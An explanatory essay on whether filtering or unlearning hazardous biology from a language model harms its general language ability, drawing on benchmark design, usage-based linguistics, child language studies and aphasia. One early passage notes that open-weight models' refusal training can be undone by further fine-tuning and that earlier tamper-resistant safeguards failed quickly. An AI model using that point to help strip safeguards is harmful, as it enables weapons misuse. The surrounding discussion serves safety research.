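# Why removing a knowledge domain may damage general language competence

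## What does it mean to remove a knowledge domain from a language model?

Removing a knowledge domain from a language model means making the model ignorant of one subject while preserving everything else. The usual example is the part of biology that could help someone build a weapon. Developers can attempt this through filtering or unlearning. Filtering leaves documents about the subject out of the training text. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses the chosen knowledge.

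Either way, the hope is that the model will lose its knowledge of dangerous virology but still know chemistry and English as well as before. Whether that is possible depends on how a model acquires knowledge and on what counts as knowing a language.

### Learning by prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a hypothetical model that continues "so long and thanks for" with *all* at a probability of 0.44, *the* at 0.33, *your* at 0.15 and *that* at 0.08. A neural network computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

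In pretraining, the main stage of training, the network predicts text one token at a time, over billions of tokens. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable next time. The process resembles a game that the computer scientist Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which one player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and the other gives the right answer after each miss. Nobody has to label the training text, because it already contains the answers.

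Loss is the measure of how badly the guessing goes. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with *all*, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If it continues with *that*, the loss is about 2.53. A prediction made with full certainty, and correct, costs nothing. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the average:

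loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(true next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale, and lower is better on both. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten candidates at every step has a perplexity of ten. In the textbook example, the model then gives *the* a probability of 0.77 after *all*, so its average loss over the two tokens is 0.54 and its perplexity is about 1.7.

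Developers still judge their models this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing models across companies. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models and found that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They used loss on OpenAI's own program code, and loss on one kind of text can differ from loss on another. A model without virology should have a high loss on virology papers, so developers need to check its loss on everything else. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that split it the same way.

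Predicting the next token draws on many kinds of knowledge. To predict *flowers* after "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", a model must have learned that roses and dahlias are flowers. To predict *enormous* after "The room wasn't just big it was", it must have learned that *enormous* lies further along the same scale as *big*. Other sentences require arithmetic, or the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Grammar also helps, because a model that predicts a plural verb after a plural subject will have a lower loss than one that does not. In pretraining, a model learns all of this through the single objective of predicting the next token.

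The distributional hypothesis is that some aspects of a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. For example, someone who has never met the word *difficult*, but sees it applied to steep hills and decisions, can work out that it means something like *hard*, because *hard* appears with the same words. A document about viruses therefore provides further evidence about every ordinary word in it, as well as information about viruses.

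A language model's design does not set aside separate places for facts and for grammar, so it has no designated biology component that a developer could remove. According to Jurafsky and Martin, training passes corrections for each error back through the network and adjusts all the weights. Different parts of the network might still specialize during training, but only experiments on trained models can settle whether they do.

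### Choosing what to forget

Interest in removing knowledge domains comes mostly from worry about misuse. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued comparable warnings about their own models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by these warnings and by a problem specific to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Even if such a model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, whoever downloads it can undo that with further training. Earlier safeguards designed to resist this consistently failed within several hundred training steps, and a developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. Teaching a model knowledge it never acquired looks much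 harder than undoing its refusals.

Developers who try to remove a knowledge domain from a model have to specify a *forget domain*, the knowledge they want the model to lack, and a *retain domain*, everything they want it to keep. The retain domain includes an *adjacent domain*, knowledge close in subject to the forget domain, such as chemistry or elementary biology when the target is dangerous biology. Any loss of ability outside the forget domain is *collateral damage*.

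O'Brien and colleagues tested each of these domains separately. For the forget domain they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts on topics such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. For the adjacent domain they used the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, a large general exam, and for the rest of the retain domain they used the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both MMLU groups because these subjects overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio to count as knowledge the model should obviously keep. A hospital would presumably want the model to keep both, so reasonable people could draw the boundary of the forget domain differently.

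### Form and use

Removing a knowledge domain could in principle also damage language ability, but "language ability" is too vague a term to test. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) divide language ability into two parts in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, based on evidence that the human brain handles them separately.

Formal competence is knowing which strings can be words in a language, how words change form, and how they combine into sentences. A speaker of standard English relies on it to write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep", even though the singular *bedroom* is next to the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on facts, reasoning, and an understanding of situations and people. For example, "Not all birds can fly" and "All birds can fly" are both grammatical, but recognizing that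 only the first is true requires knowing that some birds, such as penguins, can't fly.

Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way those meanings combine in a sentence, as formal competence. They count general conceptual knowledge, which a person could show equally well by sorting pictures, as functional competence. The distinction is clear enough for everyday words but less clear for technical ones. Knowing that a laboratory can isolate a *strain*, and that a strain can spread, looks like part of knowing how to use the word, while knowing which strain caused a given epidemic is knowledge about the world. A model can learn both from microbiology papers, so a filter that removes the papers removes a source of both. How much this matters depends on how closely vocabulary and grammar are connected. Usage-based linguists, who hold that speakers build up their language from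 the utterances they have met, think the two form a single store.

### What the common tests measure

A rise in average loss would show that a model had become worse at prediction, but not what it had become worse at predicting. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) makes this criticism of perplexity, which was still the main measure of language models but gave little detail about their grammar. It instead uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering twelve areas of English grammar, including simple agreement and subtler restrictions, such as the one that rules out "The truck has ever tipped over".

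A program generated BLiMP's sentences from templates, and some are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers." This does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, which keeps world knowledge largely out of the score. BLiMP is therefore about as direct a test of syntax as any in common use. Its vocabulary is limited, though. The templates draw on a little over 3,000 items, and the published examples include words like "casseroles" and "unicycles." A model could handle rarer words badly and still do well.

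LAMBADA tests whether a model can use context from before the final sentence to predict a passage's last word. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected 10,022 passages from novels. They kept a passage only if people could guess its last word after reading the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone, and only about one candidate in 25 met this condition. In one passage, a woman shows a man where to click the shutter, and the word to guess is *camera*, which he takes in the last sentence. The novels were unpublished, which limits how much general knowledge can help.

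LAMBADA is partly a test of language, but it mostly measures how well a model keeps track of who and what is in a scene. In more than 80% of the passages, the missing word appears earlier in the text, and nearly half the answers are proper names. Mahowald and colleagues class this kind of tracking as functional competence. A steady LAMBADA score after a domain is removed is decent evidence that the model can still follow a story, but much weaker evidence that it can still handle agreement or word formation, and hardly any evidence that it has kept its technical vocabulary.

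O'Brien and colleagues took their biology questions from an exam called MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam, which has 15,908 four-way multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics. A model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability, and guessing scores 25%. The exam was meant to test specialised knowledge that people have to study for, rather than the linguistic understanding that existing tests already covered.

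An MMLU score is therefore poor evidence about grammar. People without special training, whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online, scored 34.5%, against an estimated 89.8% for experts, and better grammar is unlikely to explain that gap. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored only 32.4% on MMLU even after extra training on question answering. On BLiMP it scored 81.5%, not far below the 88.6% of individual human judges. These are old results from a weak model, but they show that a model can have a fair amount of grammar with almost none of the knowledge that exams test.

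Removal studies often infer from an unchanged MMLU score that the model is unharmed. An unchanged score shows that the model still understands exam questions well enough to choose a letter, and that it still has the knowledge or the test-taking tricks to choose the right one. O'Brien and colleagues found that one such trick, always picking the longest answer, scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, nearly twice the rate of guessing, and they cut the test down to questions that resisted such shortcuts. A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the facts or may have trouble reading the question. Mahowald and colleagues note that tests of functional competence often require some unstated amount of formal competence, and a single percentage cannot separate the two.

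These measures can show how far the damage from removing a domain spreads. It may be limited to the domain itself, so that WMDP-Bio scores drop to the level of guessing and other scores stay the same. It may extend to related knowledge, so that the model also does worse on school biology. Or it may reach general language competence, in which case the model should do worse on minimal pairs or misjudge how words are used in ordinary prose unrelated to biology.

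## Why do usage-based linguists reject a separate lexicon and grammar?

Usage-based linguists reject the traditional split between a lexicon and a grammar. The lexicon is the list of words and idioms a speaker has memorized, and the grammar is the set of rules for combining them. If the split is real, a speaker or a model could lose part of the list and keep the rules intact. Diessel (2015) summarizes the usage-based view in *Usage-based linguistics*. In this view, a speaker's knowledge of a language comes from using it, and general mental processes that also operate outside language keep reorganizing that knowledge.

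### Words and rules

The argument for separating the lexicon from the grammar starts with limiting what speakers must memorize. They have to memorize the word *dog* because nothing else in English predicts it, but they don't need to memorize "The dog chased the plumber", because rules can produce it. The idea that the lexicon stores whatever rules cannot produce goes back at least to Leonard Bloomfield in 1933, according to the generative linguist Ramchand (2024) in *Generativity, Comparative Grammar, and the Syntax vs. the Lexicon Debates*.

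In 1957, Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative linguistics, gave the rules a stronger defense, which Futrell and Mahowald (2026) retell in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. English speakers recognize that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although both are nonsense and presumably nobody had ever said either one. Chomsky concluded that whether a sentence is grammatical could not depend on how often people say it. Generative linguists have since described grammar as a formal system that works on categories such as noun and verb, regardless of which words fill them.

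The psychologist Steven Pinker used the English past tense to argue for a separate lexicon and grammar. In *Words and Rules*, he argued that speakers retrieve irregular pasts such as *went* from memory and form regular ones such as *walked* with a rule that adds *-ed*. This explains why someone who meets a made-up verb like *glorph* can immediately say *glorphed*. In a refinement called the dual-route model, memory retrieval and the rule start at the same time, and the speaker uses whichever result arrives first, usually memory for a common verb and the rule for a rare one.

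The neuroscientist Michael Ullman's declarative/procedural model ties the two mechanisms to two memory systems in the brain. In this model, speakers store words in declarative memory, which also holds facts and events and depends on the temporal lobes. They apply grammatical rules with procedural memory, which also handles motor skills and habits and depends on the frontal lobes and basal ganglia. The model predicts that brain damage can impair vocabulary and spare grammar, or the reverse. But because words and facts share a system, even this defense of separate rules implies that someone who lost a body of facts might well lose vocabulary too and keep only the grammar intact.

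### From words to sentence patterns

Construction grammar grew out of examples that fit neither the lexicon nor the rules of grammar. Diessel, in *The Constructicon*, dates it to a group of linguists at Berkeley in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its basic unit is the construction, a learned pairing of a form with a meaning or function. A word like *banana* is clearly a construction. Construction grammarians argue that larger units are too, up to the pattern of a whole sentence, and that no boundary separates lexicon from grammar.

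*Kick the bucket* means "die", which nobody could work out from *kick* and *bucket*, so it seems to belong in the lexicon. But its verb still changes for tense, as in *kicked the bucket*. *Hazard a guess* varies more. Goldberg (2024), in *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, counted only 187 uses of it in a billion-word corpus of American English, but they made up about half of all uses of *hazard* as a verb. When 20 adults had to continue "I can't try to hazard", roughly half supplied *a guess*, so speakers evidently remember the phrase. They also vary it, since the corpus includes *hazard guesses*, *hazard a wild guess* and *hazard an educated guess*. Neither a fixed lexical entry nor general rules alone would explain why the phrase is both so predictable and so variable.

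Other constructions have fewer fixed words. In "The bigger they come, the harder they fall", only the two uses of *the* and the comparative forms are fixed. Speakers can choose the rest, and can even leave out the verbs, as in *the more, the merrier*. General rules of English do not predict this form, since *the* normally introduces a noun, and no word in the sentence means that one quantity rises with another. A speaker has to learn "the Xer, the Yer" as a unit, like the word *banana*, but can then use it like a rule to make any number of new sentences. The pattern therefore belongs in both the lexicon, where traditional linguists put unpredictable things, and the grammar, where they put open-ended ones.

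The ditransitive, or double-object construction, has no fixed words. It consists of a subject, a verb and two objects, as in "She gave him a book". Goldberg argues that this syntactic pattern has a meaning of its own. "She baked him something" implies that she intended to give it to him, although *bake* has nothing to do with giving, so the idea of transfer comes from the pattern. "She baked something for him" is less definite, because she may have baked it on his behalf, for somebody else.

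Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor argued in 1988 that being idiomatic is a matter of degree and affects every type of clause. Construction grammarians later treated even "She opens the door" as an instance of a construction, which pairs subject-verb-object order with the meaning that someone acts on something. In 1995, by contrast, Chomsky eliminated constructions from his theory and derived passives, questions and every other sentence type from a few general operations.

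Anyone who wants to keep a boundary between lexicon and grammar has to say where in this series it falls. Length can't determine this, because *kick the bucket* is longer than many regular phrases, and open slots can't either, because even the prefix *pre-* has one. Still, most constructions on a continuum could lie near its two ends. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2024) describes Remi van Trijp's computer model of basic English, which has about 35,000 constructions for words and only 40 for grammar. Those numbers reflect one researcher's design, but a traditional linguist could see the inventory as a word list and some rules. The examples are good evidence that there is no sharp line, but they don't show how much of a language lies close to where the line would be.

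### How use builds patterns

Usage-based linguists think speakers build abstract patterns from remembered utterances rather than drawing on a separate set of rules. Goldberg defines a construction as a cluster of memory traces that are similar in form, function and context. The traces are "lossy", meaning that they leave out some of the detail. Someone who has heard "Gimme the ball", "Dad gave me a bike" and "She told him a story" keeps an imperfect record of each. The records overlap because each includes a person who receives something and the thing received, and this overlap is the beginning of the ditransitive construction.

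Speakers can keep individual phrases in memory after they have learned the pattern. Ronald Langacker, one of the founders of cognitive linguistics, called the assumption that people store either the rule or its products the "rule–list fallacy". A speaker can know the pattern behind *walked* and remember *walked* too. Storing both takes more memory than the traditional lexicon, which holds only what the rules cannot supply, but human memory is large, and the results for *hazard a guess* suggest that people do store phrases they could have assembled.

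The more often an expression or pattern occurs (its token frequency), the better people remember it, an effect usage-based linguists call entrenchment. *Usage-based approaches to language and language learning*, the introduction to a 2016 journal issue, describes studies in which people processed frequent words much faster than rare ones. How often a verb occurred with particular subjects and objects also affected processing speed. The linguist Joan Bybee used entrenchment to explain which irregular verbs survive. *Keep* and *sleep* are common, and their past tenses *kept* and *slept* are stable. *Weep* and *creep* are rarer, and people sometimes say *weeped* and *creeped* because they remember the irregular forms less well and follow the general pattern instead. Pinker's race between memory and rule predicts the same thing, so the survival of *kept* does not favor either theory.

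Type frequency is the number of different words that occur in a pattern, and in Bybee's account it determines how readily speakers extend the pattern to new words. Suppose a child hears two patterns a hundred times each, one always with the same verb and the other with forty different verbs. The child learns the first as a phrase, but has good evidence that the choice of verb in the second is fairly free, and may try it with a new one. The ending *-ed* occurs with thousands of English verbs and the change from *sing* to *sang* with only a handful, so new verbs nearly always take *-ed*. Goldberg likewise holds that speakers apply a construction more broadly if they have met it in more varied instances. On this view, vocabulary matters to grammar because a pattern is general only to the extent that a speaker has met it with a range of words.

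The most common word in a pattern also affects what the pattern means. *Give* is the verb in about half of all English ditransitives, which would explain why "bake somebody something" implies a transfer. *Make* is the verb in about 40% of sentences like "She made her way into the room", and Goldberg argues that the pattern suggests someone is creating a path even when the verb is different.

Speakers also link constructions to one another. In an example from the linguist William Croft, "I didn't sleep" draws on both the pattern for verbs without an object and the pattern for negative sentences. Relative clauses generally modify a noun, but a particular type can override this property. In "He passed the exam, which surprised us", the relative clause comments on the whole event. Construction grammarians first arranged such links in a hierarchy, with specific constructions inheriting properties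 from general ones. According to Diessel, usage-based linguists have since added other kinds of association, making the hierarchy one part of a larger network.

Van Eecke and Beuls (2026), in *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora*, built such a network for more than a fragment of a language, which critics had long doubted was possible. Their program learns from two large English corpora, one of which has 137,812 utterances from news, talk shows, weblogs and telephone calls. From the sentence "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories", it makes three constructions. One recognizes the verb *tell*, another captures the ditransitive pattern, and the third represents the event of passing on information, with a speaker, an utterance and a hearer. The program links all three and counts how often each link recurs. It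 can then analyze a new sentence, "First, Moses told the people every command in the law", and it can link the same ditransitive pattern to *give* when it learns from a suitable sentence.

The finished grammar has tens of thousands of constructions, and its format does not separate those that contain particular words from those that do not. A single store can evidently work on a large scale. But the program received every sentence with its phrase structure and the roles in each event already marked, so it reveals less about how a child could find the patterns.

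### Knowing a word and knowing its subject

Usage-based linguists put grammar and vocabulary in a single store, and they also tie vocabulary to knowledge of the world. John Haiman argued in 1980 that there is no principled basis for the traditional division between dictionaries, which define words, and encyclopedias, which give facts about the things words describe. Fillmore reached a similar position with the idea of a frame, a structured piece of knowledge about a type of situation. *Buy*, *sell*, *pay* and *cost* all belong to the frame of a commercial transaction, which has a buyer, a seller, goods and money. The frame also helps to explain their grammar, since people buy goods *from* a seller but pay the seller *for* the goods. A learner with no idea of commerce would struggle to see how these verbs differ.

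Even a simple word like *drink* is hard to define without encyclopedic knowledge. Goldberg discusses one eminent linguist's definition, which amounts to "cause liquid to move into one's mouth". By that definition a person who gargles is drinking, so it needs to mention swallowing. Even then it does not distinguish sipping from gulping or chugging, and anyone who knows the word knows that these are all ways of drinking. Physicists also sometimes classify glass and sand as liquids, but nobody would say that a person who swallowed sand had drunk it. *Liquid* must therefore mean whatever people ordinarily treat as a liquid, so the definition depends on knowledge about substances.

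Understanding the noun "drink" requires knowledge of people and places. A small child who asks for a drink probably wants water, juice or milk, while an adult who asks for one at a bar is more likely to want a Manhattan or a Mojito. Each correction to the definition adds another fact about drinking, and there is no obvious boundary between facts about the word and facts about the world.

Technical words work in much the same way. English speakers talk about inoculating a patient against measles or a dish with bacteria, but not about inoculating a dish against bacteria, because the doctor wants to protect the patient and the microbiologist wants the bacteria to grow. A learner who knew nothing about either procedure would have to memorize the acceptable phrases one at a time. Like *strain*, *inoculate* is hard to divide between formal and functional competence.

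However, people also use words for things they know little about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he used both words and relied on experts to know the difference. Langacker allowed for such cases by treating some knowledge as more central to a word than the rest. For example, knowing that viruses cause disease is more central to *virus* than knowing who first photographed one. This is sensible, but it makes the connection between language and knowledge much looser. On this view, someone could lack many specialized facts about a subject and use its vocabulary only slightly less well.

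### The generative reply

Ramchand rejects much of the traditional picture and calls the choice between words and rules a "discredited dichotomy". Speakers store many regular forms as well as irregular ones. They sometimes extend patterns among irregular verbs to new verbs, which they could not do if they only memorized a list. They also break words into parts very early in recognition, even when the parts do not contribute to the meaning. Ramchand adds that the rival theories can usually describe the same sentences equally well, so only evidence about behavior or the brain can decide between them.

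Some of that evidence has disappointed generative linguists. A Jabberwocky sentence, such as "She didn't glorph their lividar", has English grammar but nonsense in place of the content words, so it ought to isolate syntax. In 2010 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues scanned people's brains as they read ordinary sentences, scrambled sentences, Jabberwocky sentences and scrambled Jabberwocky. Ordinary sentences produced more activity in the language areas than scrambled Jabberwocky did. Jabberwocky sentences and scrambled sentences fell in between, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two. In 2020 Kaufeld and colleagues recorded the brain rhythms of 29 Dutch speakers and likewise found no difference between Jabberwocky and lists of real words. Some researchers concluded that syntax is not distinct from the lexicon, as construction grammarians had said.

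Ramchand thinks this goes too far. These measurements are coarse, and finer ones find differences. For example, words with derivational endings, such as the *-ation* in *formation*, can speed up recognition of other words with the same ending, but researchers have not found this effect for inflectional endings such as *-ed*. Ramchand also points out that any theory needs both remembered units and a way of combining them. Even Goldberg's analysis of a question that begins "Wasn't it actually Everett who" needs both. It lists a question construction, a cleft, a relative clause, several noun phrases and more, which a speaker still has to fit together.

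Ramchand concludes that memory and combination are distinct but constantly interact, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. Generative linguists can no longer assume that grammar is isolated from the lexicon. Usage-based linguists can still claim that patterns depend on stored examples, but they have not shown that stored examples are all there is. The remaining question is how much grammar and the lexicon depend on each other, and Elizabeth Bates and Judith Goodman's data from children address it more directly than arguments about architecture do.

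### Language models as evidence

Goldberg privately doubted that a system trained only on text would ever use language convincingly, but changed position after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Goldberg lists six parallels between language models and speakers as usage-based linguists describe them. Both compress their experience imperfectly and generalize to similar cases, both conform to the conventions of their input, and both form networks of patterns at many levels of abstraction. Both also use context, can relate words that are far apart, and are helpful, a trait models acquire through extra training.

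Next-word prediction also produces something like a construction's open slot. After "happily ever", a model can assign nearly all the probability to one word. In "the Xer, the Yer", the probability is spread over more words wherever a speaker would have a free choice, and the likely words show what kinds of word fit there. In March 2023 Goldberg asked GPT-4 what "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino" means, and it explained the sentence correctly. *Sneeze* normally takes no object, so the meaning that the sneeze moved the foam has to come from the pattern. Goldberg tried each prompt only once, so this is more an illustration than an experiment. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite more systematic work, in which models could identify whether sentences were instances of the same construction.

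Futrell and Mahowald call language models working proofs of concept for usage-based approaches. Linguists had long doubted that a learner without a built-in grammar could get this far. McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, accepts only part of the argument, because models usually learn from far more language than a child hears and could also come to embody the formal structures that generative linguists propose. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree that models could embody such structures and that the possibility is worth testing. They add that learning from the distribution of words has already proved more powerful in models than almost anyone expected.

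Others deny that language models are evidence about human language at all. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis and colleagues (2025) note that models need vast amounts of data, and claim that infants can build syntactic structures without any relevant input. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2026) argue that models learn some languages that no human community could have, such as partly reversed English, about as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald answer that in the main study at issue, which they co-wrote, every impossible variant was harder to learn than English. Bowers and Mitchell say several were only slightly harder, so the dispute is partly about how large a difference should count.

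Usage-based linguists are divided over language models. In *No usage-based linguistics without language use*, Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues (2026) agree that models provide further evidence of how heavily languages rely on recurrent patterns, but object that models lack interaction, which they consider essential. Children work out what words mean by following other people's attention and guessing their intentions, and they speak to get things done. Bunzeck and colleagues cite a comparison of a computational model with Finnish and Polish children who were learning verb endings. Both acquired the endings in a similar order, with one exception. The children heard the "you" form very often but produced the "I" form earlier and more accurately, presumably because they have reasons to talk about themselves that word frequencies don't reflect. The model followed the frequencies and produced "you"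 well before "I".

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, takes a simpler view of use. Lupyan finds it implausible that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could not tell competent language from parroting. Futrell and Mahowald treat the lack of interaction as a limitation of current research that later work could remove. Bunzeck and colleagues review attempts so far to add interaction by rewarding small models for communicating successfully, and most of these experiments lowered the models' scores on linguistic tests.

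Models are weaker evidence about people because they learn without interaction, but their own language still depends on text. In pretraining, a model has no conversation partner, so it learns both its words and its patterns from documents. McCoy's suggestion matters more for removing knowledge. If training leads a model to a formal grammar that no longer depends on particular words, usage-based theory would describe how the model learned its language but not how it stores it.

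## Do children and patients show grammar and word knowledge coming apart?

If words and grammar form a single store, children should acquire them together and brain damage should harm them together. Bates and Goodman (1997), in *On the Inseparability of Grammar and the Lexicon*, argue that both predictions hold. They accept that grammatical structures exist and that a sentence pattern is a different kind of thing from a noun, but they place both in one lexicon, where the same mechanisms handle them.

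### Vocabulary and grammar in toddlers

Their case began with 27 children, whom researchers observed at 10, 13, 20 and 28 months. The researchers estimated each child's vocabulary from video recordings and parents' reports, and measured grammar by the average number of morphemes per utterance (*dogs* has two). Vocabulary at 20 months correlated with utterance length at 28 months at +0.83, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Two separate samples of speech at 28 months correlate with each other at only about 0.75 to 0.80, so vocabulary eight months earlier predicted utterance length about as well as a second recording would have. Utterance length at 20 months was a much poorer predictor, at +0.48. With so few children, the true value of the +0.83 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.92.

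A study of 1,800 English-speaking children gave almost the same figure, +0.84. Parents ticked the words their child said on a list of 680. For each of 37 pairs of sentences, such as "Kitty sleeping" and "Kitty is sleeping", they also picked the one that sounded more like their child. Vocabulary explained a further 32.3% of the variation in grammar after the researchers allowed for age, while age explained only a further 0.8% after they allowed for vocabulary. The link was just as strong when they left out function words such as prepositions and articles, which might have counted as both vocabulary and grammar. Italian children showed a similar pattern.

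Children's grammar and vocabulary stayed closely linked throughout, even after the children knew enough words to start combining them. If grammar required only a minimum vocabulary, children who had passed that minimum should have differed more and more in grammar. Understanding and speaking do diverge in this way, since some children understand more than 200 words and say almost none. But one late talker with 272 words at 30 months and one early talker with 315 at 17 months each had about the grammar their vocabulary would predict.

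Other cases are harder to classify. One girl had 627 words at 21 months but still spoke mostly in single words, which is normal for her age but far behind her vocabulary. She also used contrasting forms such as *falling* and *fell*, and used word endings as well as a typical child of two and a half. Bates and Goodman attribute her short utterances to a limit on how long a phrase she could remember or retrieve. That may be right, but it makes their claim harder to refute, because any gap between vocabulary and sentence length could be explained the same way.

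The past tense offers a closer test of usage-based theory. Virginia Marchman and Bates compared how many verbs children knew with how often they made mistakes such as *comed* and *goed*, which show that a child has begun to extend the *-ed* pattern. The mistakes became more common as verb vocabulary grew, and having more verbs to get wrong did not fully explain the increase. This fits Bybee's idea that speakers extend a pattern once they have met it with enough different words. The past tense was also the only case Bates and Goodman had in which a specific piece of grammar depended on a specific group of words.

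Bates and Goodman then looked for children whose grammar did not match their vocabulary. Of 19 children with brain injuries from around the time of birth, 18 had grammar within the normal range for their vocabulary, including children with damage to the usual language areas. Children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability, also showed the normal relationship. In children with Down syndrome, grammar lagged behind vocabulary, perhaps because they have trouble hearing or remembering short, unstressed words and endings. Bates and Goodman found no child who had productive grammar but knew only 100 to 300 words.

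### What the correlation could mean

Bates and Goodman acknowledge that correlation is not cause, and offer several explanations that could all be true. Knowing some words may help children hear grammatical ones. When researchers cut function words out of recorded speech and play them alone, adults recognize no more than 40–50% of them, so a child probably needs to hear them between familiar words. Grammar also helps with vocabulary, since children aged one to three can use the sentence around a new word to guess its meaning. Both explanations could hold whether grammar and vocabulary share a single store or are separate systems that help each other grow, and Bates and Goodman accept that grammar might become independent later in life. Adults in language classes often know more grammar rules than their vocabulary lets them use, so grammar can develop ahead of vocabulary in some learners.

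A third factor, such as general intelligence or a talkative family, could also improve both vocabulary and grammar. Evidence from bilingual children makes this less likely. *Relations between phonological production, grammar and the lexicon in bilingual French-English children* describes two studies of toddlers learning Spanish and English, one with 113 children and one with 26. Vocabulary in one language was more closely related to grammar in the same language than to grammar in the other. If general intelligence explained the link, a clever child should have done well in both languages. The amount of each language a child hears could still be a common cause, but that would fit the usage-based linguists' view that children learn both words and grammatical patterns from experience.

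In *Constraints on the computational component vs. grammar in the lexicon* (2000), the linguist John Grinstead objected that matching growth rates do not make grammar part of the lexicon. He cited negative commands in Spanish and Catalan. In Spanish, for example, the verb changes form from *habla* ("speak") to *no hables* ("don't speak"). Grinstead argued that children obey the constraints on such commands from the beginning, so they must have a grammatical component that does not depend on particular words. Usage-based researchers replied that children could learn the commands item by item. A correlation cannot show whether grammar is separate from the lexicon, because a child could have a few grammatical constraints from birth and still need vocabulary for everything else.

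A more direct approach is to test whether one ability or two better explains children's answers. If there were only one, then among children at the same overall level, knowing one grammatical form should predict knowledge of other grammatical forms no better than it predicts knowledge of words. *The separability of early vocabulary and grammar knowledge* (Donnelly, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) examined individual answers from the kind of checklist that Bates and Goodman used, allowing for the possibility that the scores distort the underlying abilities. It found that vocabulary and grammar were very strongly related but clearly separable by the age of two, and under some conditions by 18 months.

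This counts against the strongest version of Bates and Goodman's claim, that grammar and vocabulary are inseparable. It is weaker evidence against a single store, because the contents of one store could still form clusters. The results also fit mutualism, in which distinct abilities become correlated because each helps the other to develop. Earlier, *On the dimensional structure of vocabulary and grammar in early language development* found that the two formed one dimension at around 18 months and more than one at around 28 months. Mutualism predicts that two abilities become more closely correlated with age, so that result fit it poorly too. The result looked more like a single system that gradually divides.

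The children's data are good evidence that early grammar depends on vocabulary, but weaker evidence about the effects of removing a domain, because the checklist covers only 680 words. A child who goes from 100 words to 500 is learning the basic patterns of English. An adult who lost 500 technical terms would still have many thousands of other words to support those patterns.

### Aphasia

The argument about adults has centered on *double dissociation*, in which one patient loses grammar but keeps words and another loses words but keeps grammar. With only the first patient, the explanation could be that the grammar test was harder. The second patient rules that out, so neuropsychologists have traditionally inferred that the two abilities depend on different systems.

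Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, once seemed to show that grammar and word knowledge can be lost separately. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and leave out function words and endings. They can understand "The apple was eaten by the girl", because apples don't eat girls, but often fail on "The boy was pushed by the girl", where only the grammar shows who did what. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but have trouble finding and understanding words. By the 1980s many researchers had concluded that people with Broca's aphasia had lost grammar and people with Wernicke's had lost word meaning.

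Bates and Goodman argue that neither Broca's nor Wernicke's patients lose only grammar or only word knowledge. Every known form of aphasia includes some difficulty with finding words, so nobody has found a patient with damaged grammar and an intact lexicon. Wernicke's patients also make many grammatical errors, usually by substituting one ending for another. These errors are easy to miss in English, which has few endings, but obvious in languages such as Italian and Hungarian. Many Broca's patients can still notice grammatical mistakes in other people's speech, which suggests that they have kept much of their grammatical knowledge but have trouble using it.

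Healthy people can show similar symptoms. When experimenters gave college students distorted or speeded-up speech, the students made less use of word endings but could still use normal word order. Endings are short, quiet and easy to lose, so damage to a general process could affect them especially. This is a good reason not to treat agrammatic speech as proof of a broken grammar module. But it doesn't show that grammar and words share a system, since noise could impair two separate systems.

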